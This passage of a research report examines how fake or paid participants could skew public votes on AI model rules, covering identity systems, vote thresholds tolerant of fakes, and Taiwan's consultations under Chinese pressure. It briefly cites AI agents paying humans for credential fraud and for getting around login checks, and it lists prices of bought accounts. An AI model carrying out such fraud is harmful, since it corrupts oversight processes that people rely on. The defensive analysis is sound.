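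Transaction records can't show what the operators agreed with their members, and some people may have handed over their keys for convenience. The researchers doubt that this was common, because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from customers. Two of the biggest operators also confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman hold its currency, but they had little to gain from such embarrassing results.

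These operators wanted money and had little influence over votes. Idena gave each pool a single vote, however many accounts it contained, so the large pools had 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. Accounts outside the pools had about 89% of the votes. This suggests that counting accounts under common control as one voter would be a good defence for an alignment process. On Idena, though, the operators revealed themselves because pooling openly saved them money. A government that wanted votes would keep its accounts apart and accept the extra cost. If it paid 200 people the full median reward of $14, a round of voting would cost it $2,800.

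Idena also put warnings on the test pages from December 2020 to tell recruits what was going on, but few broke away from their operators. Many may not have understood the warnings, or may have had no reason to care because they had come for the pay.

### World ID and the iris scan

World ID comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. To enrol at the highest level, a person visits an Orb, a device that scans the iris and converts its pattern into a code. The system checks that code against the codes of people already enrolled. According to Euronews (2024), software then splits each code into three pieces and stores them in databases owned by outside institutions, including universities in the US and Germany. The user's phone holds the World ID and can prove to a website that the user is a unique person.

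Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of World ID check: a selfie, a government document and an iris scan at an Orb. Each website chooses its level, so one that accepts World ID may not require the iris scan. A convener that accepted a selfie to avoid putting people off would lose much of the protection against duplicate participants.

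The company's enrolment figures can also mislead. In April 2025 it counted 26.1 million World IDs but only 12.35 million verified people, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. Fortune (2025) put the number of verified people at about 13 million that June, and it had passed 18 million by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a vote open only to verified people would leave out nearly everyone. Growth may not fix this soon, because after layoffs in 2026 the company decided to concentrate on the US, the UK, Germany, Japan and South Korea and scale back in most other markets, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*.

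### Bans, deletion orders and resale

Regulators in several countries have stopped World's iris scans, mainly over privacy and its cryptocurrency payments to participants. Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025, and the Philippines ordered it to stop that autumn, according to heise online's *Data protection violation*. Colombia then ordered it to close permanently, when it had nearly two million registered users there (Biometric Update, *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*). In November 2025, Thailand's regulator told the company to delete the iris scans of 1.2 million people (The Record, *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, 2025). The company paused its service there but planned to challenge the decision in court. In February 2026, before a planned relaunch in Barcelona, Spain's regulator issued only a warning and did not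 find that the company had broken the law (PPC Land, 2026).

Tools for Humanity says it stores no personal or biometric data. But some trace of each iris has to exist somewhere, or the system couldn't recognise a person who came back for a second account. Privacy therefore conflicts with security, because someone who had every trace of their iris deleted could presumably enrol again elsewhere and get a second vote.

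There is some evidence of a trade in World IDs. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese websites offered credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that the price was once $30. At that price, 200 accounts would cost $6,000. In August 2024 the Singapore Police Force (2024) arrested five people suspected of offering to buy or sell accounts. According to its preliminary findings, three of them had recruited people to sign up and then taken over their accounts for cash. The Nation Thailand's *DSI raids 5 sites in iris-scan-for-crypto case* reports that Thai investigators have raised concerns that criminals could misuse the identity data for "mule accounts", which people open for someone else to use. None of these sources describes anyone using bought accounts to vote, or a government buying them.

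World could make its accounts less attractive to buyers by letting people return to an Orb, cancel their old ID and get a new one, because buyers would not know how long a purchased ID would last. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, World had planned this but not introduced it by December 2023. They warn that stopping sales can lead buyers to rent people instead, as happened on Idena. Regular face checks would not prevent this, because the person being paid would be there to pass them.

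A government might also attack the Orb. In its white paper, which the researchers quote, the company expects that the Orb "may get spoofed or compromised by determined actors". A compromised Orb might be able to enrol people who don't exist, which would be more useful to an attacker than buying accounts one by one.

### Estonia, Latvia and the EU wallet

Estonia's Rahvaalgatus and Latvia's ManaBalss are websites where people sign proposals for their parliaments. Estonia's parliament has to consider a proposal once 1,000 permanent residents aged 16 or over have signed it. In Latvia the threshold is 10,000 citizens, also aged 16 or over. Estonians sign with a digital identity on a card or phone, and Latvians can also log in through their bank. The websites don't have to check that each person is unique, because the state or the bank did this when it issued the identity.

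Someone who lends out their state digital identity takes a much bigger risk than someone who sells a World ID, because the same login can open their bank account and official records. But they can avoid that risk by keeping the login and voting as the buyer asks.

The rules of these websites also limit what an attacker could gain. A signature can only support a proposal, so a hostile group can't vote proposals down as it could on Polis. If the group gets a proposal to parliament, elected members still have to debate it. An AI developer could use a similar rule to choose which proposals its panel must discuss, and leave the decision to the panel.

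A genuine identity doesn't always show that someone is entitled to vote. Estonia also issues digital identities to foreigners who live abroad, through its e-Residency programme. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) compares how people enrol in different identity systems, and the steps it lists for Estonia, including a CV and a bank card, appear to be those for e-Residency. A foreign agent could get one of these identities legally, so a convener who wants to hear only from residents must check residence as well as identity. Relying on a state doesn't necessarily avoid biometrics, since India's Aadhaar takes fingerprints, iris scans and a face photograph.

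EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents, by the end of 2026. A convener could then accept people from all 27 countries through a common standard instead of supporting dozens of national logins. However, using a wallet is voluntary, so most Europeans may not have one even if every country meets the deadline.

| | Idena's tests | World ID's iris scan | State or bank identity |
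|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | That a person can solve puzzles at a set time | That an iris hasn't enrolled before | Official records, and sometimes biometrics |
| Whom voters must trust | Other participants and the software | The makers and operators of the Orb, and the holders of the codes | The government or bank |
| Price of a rented or bought identity | Less than the reward, usually a few dollars a round | Allegedly $30 in 2023 | No reliable figure |
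| Who is shut out | People who can't see the pictures or be online at the set time | People far from an Orb, in countries that ban it, or unwilling to be scanned | People without the right documents, device or bank account |

### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

People may not want to show a passport to give their opinion of a chatbot. In 2024 Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. *On AI & personhood credentials* summarises the proposal. Its publisher, a16z crypto, has a stake in the idea because it is the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Tools for Humanity.

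An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It then sends a digital credential to the applicant's phone. When the person visits a voting site, the phone combines a secret in the credential with the name of the site to produce a code. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates mathematically that the code comes from a valid credential and reveals nothing else. The site accepts one vote for each code.

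If the person tries to vote again, the phone produces the same code and the site rejects the vote. On another site, the same credential produces a different code, so the two sites can't compare their records to track the person. The issuer knows who received a credential but, if the system works as intended, can't tell where they use it.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, so someone with a government credential and a World ID could vote twice on a site that accepts both. This is a much smaller problem than one operator with a thousand accounts.

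Anonymity also prevents the organiser from contacting a random sample of participants to check that they really took part. The organiser can block a group of codes with suspiciously similar votes, but can't find out whether the codes belong to a foreign government's recruits or to members of a local church.

*Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a system of this kind based on the EU wallet, in which people use their official identity to obtain anonymous tokens. It acknowledges several limitations. The design excludes people from outside the EU who have no wallet identity, and anyone without a suitable device. A government can cut someone off by revoking their identity, although their existing tokens still work until the current period ends. A token shows only that a person vouches for the software visiting the site, and that person may have handed everything over to an AI agent.

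World now offers a tool that lets AI agents act for verified people. In a public vote, this would make it even easier for participants to submit a chatbot's opinions as their own.

There is also a market for getting past identity checks. *Clear Human Web* cites research on a website where AI agents offer to pay human workers for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks. The median price is $25.

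### Voting when some of the voters are fake

No identity check catches every fake, so an organiser can choose a voting rule that tolerates some. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) works out how large a majority such a rule must require. The paper assumes that one option is the status quo, which stays in place unless a proposal wins.

Let *s* be the share of votes that are fake. In the worst case for safety, all the fakes vote for the proposal. If exactly half of the honest voters also support it, its share of the vote is:

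*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 1/2 + *s*/2

A proposal whose support exceeds this threshold must have the support of a majority of honest voters, however the fake voters voted. With 1,000 votes, 200 of them fake, *s* is 20% and the proposal needs more than 600 votes. Even if all 200 fake votes are in favor, more than 400 of the 800 honest voters must also have voted for it.

The same rule lets the fakes obstruct a popular change. If all 200 vote no, the proposal still needs more than 600 votes, and now every one has to come from an honest voter. That takes more than 75% of them. In general, the honest support it needs is more than:

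(1 + *s*) / (2 × (1 − *s*))

| Share of votes that are fake | Support needed to pass, more than | Honest support needed if all fakes vote no, more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |
| One third | 66.7% | 100%, so it can't pass |

Once a third of the votes are fake, the attacker can block any change, even one that all the honest voters want. The rule still prevents the attacker from forcing a change through.

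Fake voters are much harder to guard against when there is no status quo to fall back on. Shahaf and colleagues cite an earlier result about voting rules that give nobody a reason to create fake voters. In one standard model, such a rule can do little more than follow a unanimous vote, and if the voters disagree, it has to pick a winner at random.

The choice of status quo therefore matters a great deal for an AI constitution. If the developer's existing text stays in force unless a proposal wins, the rule makes that text harder for foreign actors to change, but also harder for the public. This may suit the government with a claim to the disputed island. If the chatbot currently avoids the subject, that government only has to block a proposal that would make it answer.

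### Estimating the number of fakes

The organiser also has to know *s*, or at least a safe upper limit for it. To estimate it, Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles. AI can now produce convincing profiles cheaply, so the organiser would need stronger checks, such as video calls or visits. Even these would miss real people who had rented out their accounts.

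If the organiser underestimates the share of fake votes, a proposal can pass without the support of most honest voters. Suppose the organiser thinks 5% of the votes are fake and sets the bar at 52.5%, but the true share is 20%. If all the fake votes are yes, the proposal can pass with the support of only 41% of honest voters. Overestimating the share makes it needlessly hard to pass changes that honest voters support, so an attacker could benefit from making the organiser overestimate it.

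Low turnout makes matters worse, because an attacker can make all its accounts vote while many honest people don't. If 200 of a site's 1,000 members are fake and only half of the 800 honest members vote, the fakes cast a third of the votes and can block everything. *Safe Voting* (2020) extends the theory to voters who abstain. It also describes adding imaginary votes for the status quo, which gives the same result as a higher bar when everyone votes. With 1,000 votes, 200 of them fake, the organiser adds 200 votes for the status quo and then applies an ordinary majority. This may be easier to explain to voters, who can see how many votes the organiser has added to offset fakes.

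### What verified people can still do together

Identity checks don't stop paid voters or honest campaigners from voting together, since each of them is a real person with one vote.

The 2026 simulations of authenticated voters show how a coalition can also gain influence beyond its own votes. In *Rules Before Oracles*, a coalition flooded the poll with arguments repeating the same reasons. This cut coverage, the share of all distinct reasons that appears on a voter's short list, from 81% to 34%. With the ranking formula that weights links by how many people drew them, coverage fell to 44%, which reduced the loss by only about a fifth.

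Repetition caused roughly four fifths of the damage. Attaching an argument to a popular one did no harm, and attackers who signed one another's links to get around the formula weakened their own attack. In runs where all the authors gave proper reasons for their views, a random list of arguments covered a wider range during a flood than the ranked list did. A convener could therefore fill some places on the list at random, so that no coalition can secure them by endorsing its own posts.

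These results concern what voters see, and don't show that the attacks would change any votes. In Alssadi and colleagues' model, each simulated voter's opinion fixes their vote from the start, so reading a poor list of arguments can't change it. One of their test questions was whether to introduce a basic income in response to AI. Real people who saw only a third of the reasons might well vote differently on such a question, but testing this would require an experiment with human participants.

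### Privacy, exclusion and a worldwide vote

An identity check can change a result by driving people away. A dissident may decide not to vote on how chatbots describe their government if they must log in with an ID issued by that government, even if the cryptography would have hidden their vote. The government's supporters have no such worry. The vote would then lean towards the government even with no fake accounts, and the organiser might mistake the result for public opinion.

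To limit this, an organiser could let unverified people vote too and publish their results separately. If the two groups broadly agree, the identity check probably didn't matter. A large difference could mean fake accounts got in, or that people who avoided the check hold different views. The organiser would have to investigate before deciding which group to believe.

In-person gatherings are another way to check that each participant is a different person without using identity documents. Everyone attends at the same hour, perhaps in many cities, and receives one anonymous token, so nobody can collect tokens in two places. The organiser stores no iris scans. But people who are ill, at work or far from a venue would miss out, and an attacker could still pay others to attend and hand over their tokens.

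In a worldwide vote, some of the governments issuing identities may themselves be attackers. A voting site that accepts identities from every government has to trust the one that claims the disputed island. That government could issue valid credentials to citizens who don't exist, and neither zero-knowledge proofs nor limits of one vote per credential would reveal it. Organisers could reduce the danger by fixing each country's share of the vote in advance. A country allotted 3% would then keep 3% however many identities its government issued, although the government might still control that share.

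World ID doesn't rely on each government to say who is a person, but it makes one company responsible for this everywhere, and that company can't operate in some countries. If OpenAI used World ID for a vote on its own models, people would have to trust two organisations with ties to Sam Altman. A mixture of state, private and in-person credentials would include more people and give no single issuer complete control, but it would also let some people vote more than once, and attackers would look for the issuer with the weakest checks.

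The choice of issuers can become part of the dispute. If the island has its own authorities, accepting the identity cards they issue would imply that the island governs itself. If the organiser accepts only the claimant government's cards, many islanders may refuse to apply for one, and the people with the most at stake would have no vote on how the chatbot describes their home.

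## Taiwan's open consultations under pressure from China

Taiwan is the closest real case to the disputed island in the earlier examples. It governs itself as a democracy, China claims it as its territory, and its government has asked citizens about policy online for more than a decade. In 2023 it used public input to write a constitution for a language model. But the best-documented manipulation of an open Taiwanese site took place on PTT, an ordinary discussion forum, and Taiwanese people seem to have done much of it.

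### What Taiwan's intelligence agency counts

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which regularly reports to parliament on Chinese attempts to sway public opinion, recorded 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 in 2024 (Taipei Times, 2026). In the same report, it counted more than 2.314 million pieces of disinformation (The Tribune, *Taiwan's top intelligence agency says China using fake news sites, bot networks*). In the first nine months of 2026, the bureau found over 2.5 million "disputed or false" items, about 48% more than a year earlier (AsiaOne, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*, 2026). Nearly 70% were on Facebook, and the share on Threads, Meta's text-based network, had doubled (SETN, *中共操認知戰介選！國安局示警*).

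These totals depend on how hard the bureau looks and on what it counts. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that by early April 2025 the bureau had found about 3,600 suspicious accounts and more than 510,000 disputed messages. To reach the full-year totals, it must have found an average of about 14,000 accounts and 600,000 messages in each remaining quarter, almost four times as many accounts as in the first quarter but less than a fifth more messages. China may have opened many accounts that posted little, but the bureau may also have improved its detection or counted "fake" accounts differently from "suspicious" ones.

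A disputed message isn't necessarily false, and the totals don't show how many people read or believed the messages. They also don't cover votes in a consultation or signatures on a petition.

In November 2026, Taiwanese officials and Meta described the same Threads accounts differently. Shortly before Taiwan's local elections, officials reported to Meta nearly 2,700 accounts that they suspected were part of a Chinese campaign. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) describes an internal government report on 2,400 of them. The accounts fell into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, and 74% gave their location as China. Meta removed the accounts but said that most had no followers and none had posted about the election.

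Taiwanese officials said such accounts often start with harmless posts, for example about fortune-telling, and later post attacks on the government and announcements that the user will give up voting. Some of the accounts may still have been at the harmless stage, which would fit both descriptions. The officials also reported that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos. These drew 2.35 million interactions, so that part of the campaign reached some people, unless other fake accounts supplied many of the interactions.

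V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that rates democracies, asks experts on each country how routinely foreign governments use social media to spread false or misleading information there. Taiwan has repeatedly ranked as the most exposed. Unlike the bureau's figures, these ratings can be compared across countries. But they measure expert opinion about how often the attempts happen, not whether they work, and the experts presumably read the same news reports as everyone else.

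### A forum with accounts for sale

PTT is a text-based bulletin board often compared to Reddit. Graphika's *The Dragon's Digital Fingerprint*, a 2020 report on disinformation in Taiwan, cites local reporting that users built up PTT accounts and sold them to political buyers on auction sites. Accounts with longer histories or more administrative privileges cost more. A researcher told Graphika that an "internet army" of paid posters could be hired for about $330 a month.

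This trade is a problem for any consultation that trusts older accounts more than new ones, because attackers can buy old accounts instead of waiting for their own to age.

Much of the manipulation on PTT was domestic. A 2022 Taipei city government report covered 12 PTT accounts, some of which were accused of spreading disinformation about COVID-19 to influence opinion of the government's performance. According to Hioe (2022), four city employees reportedly ran ten of the accounts, and the other two couldn't be traced.

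The evidence of Chinese involvement varies in strength. In July 2020 several accounts posted material on PTT, apparently to discredit Taiwanese intelligence and political research bodies. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 linked the posts to a hacking group backed by China, as 何 reported in *【資安團隊TeamT5專訪】中國資訊戰手法升級 「駭客加入戰局」偵測難度高*. An unnamed official told the Taipei Times (2022) that Chinese accounts had altered PTT posts, which others then spread on Facebook and Chinese sites. TeamT5's finding is stronger because it connects the posts to a particular group.

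*US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election*, a peer-reviewed study, looked for coordination in about two million PTT posts and comments. It linked any two users who had commented on the same post more than 200 times. One cluster stood apart from the rest, and its activity jumped at exactly 10 a.m. Some of its accounts had American IP addresses but were active at the same hours as accounts in Taiwan, so their users were probably hiding their location with VPNs.

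The study treats this as a sign of premeditated coordination and notes that it resembles the behaviour of Chinese content farms, websites that mass-produce articles. But a marketing firm in Taipei whose staff start work at ten might leave the same pattern. The study also warns against attributing foreign interference by internet address alone. Because addresses can be disguised, a convener who blocked those in China would mostly stop people who hadn't tried to hide their location.

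### The buses at Kansai Airport

For some time, Taiwan's best-known example of Chinese disinformation was a story from September 2018. After a typhoon closed Kansai International Airport in Japan, false reports spread that buses from the Chinese embassy had rescued Taiwanese travellers. The reports led to fierce criticism of Taiwan's office in Osaka, and its director took his own life soon afterwards. Many news outlets blamed the false story, though his widow said he had feared humiliation by his superiors.

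People still disagree about where the story began. Graphika says a user with a Chinese internet address first posted it on PTT. *Taiwan's War on Fake News Is Hitting the Wrong Targets* (Aspinwall, 2020) reports that a senior Taiwanese official traced the post to a content farm in Shanghai, while a Taiwanese court identified its author as a university student in Taiwan. According to the Taipei Times (2018), PTT's founder, Ethan Tu, said that Chinese media had published the story first, Taiwanese media had picked it up, and PTT users had exposed it as false within two hours.

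More than one of these versions could be partly true, since a student could have repeated something from a Chinese website. China's state-run *Global Times* helped spread the story, which suited Beijing, but there is no proof that China started it. Aspinwall found that the officials who called it a Chinese plot had never produced evidence or corrected themselves.

Prosecutors also accused a paid group in Taiwan of using PTT to attack the Osaka office. The Taiwan High Court's *臺灣高等法院刑事判決 113年度憲更上易字第3號* sets out the allegations. An organiser paid members of a private chat group up to about NT$10,000 (roughly $330) a month each to support or criticise chosen posts, and they sent back screenshots as proof. At 5:57 p.m. on 6 September 2018, a shared account posted an attack on the office, and a minute later the organiser told the group to make it more visible.

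Two defendants received five-month sentences in 2022, but the Constitutional Court sent the case back for retrial in 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In February 2025 the High Court dismissed the case because the offences no longer existed, and no verdict on the allegations now stands. The allegations did not involve a foreign government.

The screenshots show that a paymaster needs proof that the people it hired did the work. A voting site can make that proof less useful by letting participants change their votes privately until the deadline. Someone could then send the paymaster a screenshot and later change their vote.

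### Closing the door to new accounts

During the airport dispute, PTT stopped taking applications for new accounts and blamed a "loose registration process". Hioe (2018) noted a recent influx of suspicious users but considered the reason for the halt unclear. Some users thought PTT wanted to keep candidates' promoters out before the local elections.

PTT reopened general registration more than two years later. According to *PTT 解封重新開放一般 Email 註冊,須 AOTP 手機驗證*, a report on a Taiwanese technology site, new users had to verify their account by sending a text message from a number on a monthly contract with a Taiwanese phone company, and each number could support only one account.

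The report says the halt stopped the rapid growth of ghost accounts. It also mentions complaints that PTT's users were getting older while Dcard, a rival forum, attracted students. Another possible drawback is that existing accounts presumably became more valuable to buyers once nobody could open a new one.

PTT's new phone check, which rejects foreign numbers, would have stopped at least one reported foreign operation. In 2022 the official quoted in the Taipei Times said China had planted 20 accounts on another Taiwanese forum, CK101, using foreign phone numbers and email providers. The check would not have stopped a Taiwanese person from selling an account or posting for pay.

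Tu opposes requiring people to register under their real names, according to KUNC's *Misinformation is becoming more sophisticated in Taiwan* (2023). A phone check is a compromise because other users still see only a nickname, while the phone company knows who holds the number.

### vTaiwan and Join

Taiwan has two better-known platforms that, unlike PTT, were meant to produce decisions. Volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, started one of them, vTaiwan, in 2014 at a minister's request. Usually, people discussed a problem online and voted on statements in Polis, and then officials, companies and citizens worked through the results in a public meeting. Its most famous case, in 2015, was about how to regulate Uber, and the government used points of agreement from the vote in its later rules.

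The government runs Join, a platform where people can comment on draft regulations and start petitions. If a petition gets 5,000 signatures within 60 days, the responsible ministry must reply publicly, though it can refuse the request. People must register and verify their contact details before they sign. As a volunteer project, vTaiwan has generally required less verification.

Neither Polis nor Join has an ordinary reply button. Join shows arguments for and against a petition in separate columns, and users can rate them but not answer them directly. Audrey Tang, who worked on vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's first digital minister, has long argued that leaving out replies discourages trolls because they can't start a quarrel.

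Removing replies probably makes these sites more pleasant, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who only wants to vote. It might help one, because other participants can't reply to a suspicious statement with a warning.

### Why there is no well-known attack on them

Press accounts of the National Security Bureau's reports name Facebook, Threads, YouTube, X, TikTok, PTT and Dcard as places where China spreads its messages. They do not mention vTaiwan or Join.

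Good design might explain this, at least for Join. An attacker needs 5,000 verified accounts to get a petition answered, and a civil servant can still reject it. This explanation fits vTaiwan less well, since its open Polis votes had the same weaknesses as Polis votes elsewhere.

Low stakes seem a better explanation. vTaiwan dealt with subjects such as ride-hailing and online alcohol sales, while the bureau says Chinese campaigns concentrate on distrust of the United States, Taiwan's military and President Lai Ching-te. Beijing has little reason to influence policy on vTaiwan's subjects, and it can reach far more people on Facebook than on vTaiwan.

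Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. Researchers found the 10 a.m. cluster because PTT shows the internet address behind each post. Polis's exported files contain no addresses, and only the government has Join's technical records. If good design were the main reason no attacks are known, those records should contain failed attempts, such as batches of registrations from the same few phones. The government could publish how many registrations and signatures it has rejected without naming anyone. Until it does, the most plausible explanation is low stakes combined with little scrutiny.

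### Public input into a Taiwanese language model

Taiwan's consultations on AI could matter more to Beijing. In 2023 the digital ministry and the Collective Intelligence Project held "alignment assemblies", public discussions about how AI should behave. These combined an online Polis vote with meetings in Taipei and Tainan. The ministry's April 2024 transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, records Tang telling the companies that the process had helped write "constitutional documents" for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. Anyone could already download a pilot version of the model.

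This makes TAIDE similar to Anthropic's experiment, but Taiwan faces a far more obvious attacker. The transcript leaves out who could join the Polis vote and which rules came from it, so we can't work out how much effort an attack would have taken.

Even word choice can be sensitive in such a model. Tang described a test the ministry planned for AI systems, which would check whether a model translates "potato" with the word used in Taiwan rather than the one used in mainland China. The mainland word means "peanut" to many Taiwanese, so the test is partly about being understood. But a rule about vocabulary can also decide whose usage counts as correct.

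### The 2024 assembly, step by step

In March 2024 the ministry held an assembly on how large online platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", meaning the accuracy and reliability of information. The assembly is probably the closest thing yet to an alignment process with defences against a hostile state, although it dealt more with platforms' duties than with rules for how a model behaves.

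The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers. In a talk on archive.tw, Tang said the messages came from 111, a number people know belongs to the government. This made it harder for a fraudster to send fake invitations, but it didn't prove anything about the people who replied.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports 1,760 valid responses. The organisers selected participants from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten. Software managed the speaking order and prompted quiet members to talk. Each group put forward two questions, and eight experts answered questions in a joint session. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024)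 reports that 436 people completed surveys both before and after the discussion.

An attacker could not have chosen which phone numbers received an invitation, and would have had only one afternoon to influence the participants. A hostile participant could have argued with only about nine of the 447 people taking part. The results were averages and percentages, so no small group had a veto.

The recruitment also had weaknesses. Fewer than one in a hundred invitations produced a valid response. If 0.1% of the people invited had been hostile agents, as in the earlier example, and all of them had replied, they would have made up about 11% of the responses. The organisers also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals by sending the survey link to companies or sharing it on social networks. An attacker could get such a link without receiving a text. Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of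 digital practitioners, and the ministry doesn't say how many of these practitioners were recruited through companies or social networks.

The participants were also less typical than the selection suggests. More than a third had postgraduate degrees, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with about 54% nationally. Nobody took part from Kinmen and Matsu, the Taiwanese islands nearest to China, even though the organisers had selected people from there.

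### How discussion changed people's minds

*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the main questions, including whether self-regulation by platforms or government supervision was better. Participants largely wanted both. The table shows the level of support for some of the proposals, and its earlier figures are calculated from the changes the ministry reported.

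| Proposal | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should take primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should take primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should make companies suspend AI systems that violate the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Most of these majorities were so large that a few planted members could not have reversed them. But in the last case, support fell by 27.5 percentage points in an afternoon, and by the end the majority would have disappeared if about 25 more people had changed their minds.

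The participants may have heard good arguments against disclosure, for instance that it would help people evade the rules. Deliberation is meant to let people change their minds for such reasons, but the fall in support also shows how much a slanted briefing or a false expert might have achieved. To balance the material, the ministry took advice from seven scholars and included arguments for and against each proposal. It reports no comparison group that answered the surveys without taking part, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the experts, the briefing or the conversation.

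The groups also leaned towards giving every platform user a unique anonymous digital ID. This resembles the personhood credentials that researchers proposed later that year and has similar benefits and problems.

No attack on the assembly has come to light, so its defences remain untested.

### From the assembly to a law on scam advertisements

On 17 April 2024, Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The requests included labels on AI-generated content, sources for what chatbots say, and temporary suspension of accounts that keep posting deceptive content. Meta's representative supported labelling but noted that AI-generated content isn't always harmful. The companies were positive about letting the ministry evaluate their models, though that committed them to little.

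The ministry also connects the assembly to an anti-fraud law that parliament passed in July 2024. The law makes large advertising platforms responsible for keeping fraud out of their advertisements and requires disclosure when an advertisement uses a deepfake of a person. Tang has described the assembly's members as jurors who helped "steer the advertisement-recommendation system together".

The ministry's own report is more cautious, saying that the assembly's opinions "correspond to" a draft the cabinet had recently proposed. None of the assembly's four main topics was specifically about fraudulent advertisements. The assembly may have made the law easier to defend, but there is little evidence that the government would have dropped it without the assembly. An attacker who gained control of the assembly might therefore have changed the government's public arguments more than its policy.

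Some of Tang's other descriptions are also more favorable than the official report. Tang speaks of "thousands of valid responses", whereas the ministry counted 1,760. Tang also says the 447 people mirrored the population in education and occupation, but they didn't. These may only be hurried simplifications, but they matter when other governments treat the assembly as a model.

### How well Taiwan's other defences work

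Taiwan also tries to limit the damage that false stories do outside its consultations. Ministries publish corrections quickly, volunteers check rumours, and officials sometimes warn people about a false story before it spreads.

The airport story shows that a quick correction helps only if it reaches the people who heard the original story. If Tu is right, PTT users exposed the story within two hours, but politicians and foreign journalists were still repeating a doubtful account of its origin more than a year later.

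Cofacts, a g0v project independent of the government, addresses part of this problem. Much of Taiwan's political gossip circulates in private groups on the messaging app LINE, where neither the company nor researchers can see it. Users can forward suspicious messages to the Cofacts chatbot or add it to a group. More than 2,000 volunteers check the messages and write replies. The 2024 election study found 140,314 submissions in the database, of which volunteers had labelled 47% as rumours and 21% as not rumours. The rest were opinions or not articles.

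The study cites research in which the combined judgements of ordinary people were about as accurate as those of experts. That is evidence about the quality of the checking, but it doesn't measure how many people in a LINE group read a correction or changed their minds. Cofacts also can't check a message that nobody forwards.

In some experiments in other countries, advance warnings made people better at recognising manipulation. The effects tend to be modest and to fade, and an experiment that shows people one warning is very different from an election campaign.

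Tang told the AI companies that Taiwan's "information resilience ecosystem" had countered attacks during the January 2024 election "pretty well", and credited it with low polarisation afterwards. Tang may be right, but the attacks might have failed anyway. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing calls separatist, did badly in the 2018 local elections, and experts told Aspinwall that Chinese influence probably wasn't a significant cause. If Chinese campaigns don't decide elections even when the DPP loses, we should be careful about crediting Taiwan's defences when it wins. The Atlantic Council (2020) noted how little academic research had measured the full scope and impact of these operations.

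Disinformation's effect on trust may matter more than its effect on votes. Experts who spoke to Chew for *Tackling doubt and distrust* (2026) said that disinformation can weaken faith in the democratic system even if it doesn't directly change how people vote.

Accusations of disinformation can do the same. The Atlantic Council described social media users who labelled any China-friendly opinion, and anyone who held it, as Chinese. But KUNC reported data in which about half of the misleading narratives were domestic. The Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with China, won a third of the vote in the 2024 presidential election. If a Taiwanese AI consultation removed every statement that resembled a Chinese talking point, it would silence many of these voters along with the fake accounts.

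### Tang's account and vTaiwan's decline

Tang presents Taiwan as proof that a government can respond to manipulation by inviting more participation. Critics reply that vTaiwan never had much power. The government didn't have to act on its results, and in 2018 Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped establish it, called this its big flaw. Its use for national policy fell sharply after that year. It depended on unpaid volunteers and on ministers willing to bring it problems, and officials could use Join instead.

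The two sides are partly talking about different things. Polis helped find agreement about Uber, and the 2024 assembly produced clear answers to some difficult questions. But a method can work well when it is used and still give the public little power, because ministers decide when to use it.

The critics want governments to commit to the results in advance, though binding results would also be a more attractive target for manipulation. Taiwan could start by promising to act on an assembly's conclusions only when the majority was large and a second random panel, with different experts, reached the same answer. Most of the 2024 proposals might well have passed this test. The proposal on disclosing algorithms would probably have needed another discussion, because its support had fallen steeply to 55.6%.

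## Paid and recruited citizens in Moldova and Romania

The Moldovans who took money for their votes in October 2024 were citizens on the electoral roll, and each voted once, so none of the identity checks described so far would have stopped them. A few weeks later, a Romanian court annulled a presidential election after a TikTok campaign, and Romanians still disagree about who was behind the campaign.

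### Ilan Shor's network and the 2024 votes

On 20 October 2024, Moldovans voted in a presidential election and a referendum on adding the goal of joining the European Union to their constitution. Ilan Shor, a businessman whom a Moldovan court had sentenced in his absence to 15 years in prison for fraud and money laundering, campaigned against the EU from abroad. ThePrint reported that he openly offered to pay Moldovans to persuade others to vote no in the referendum.

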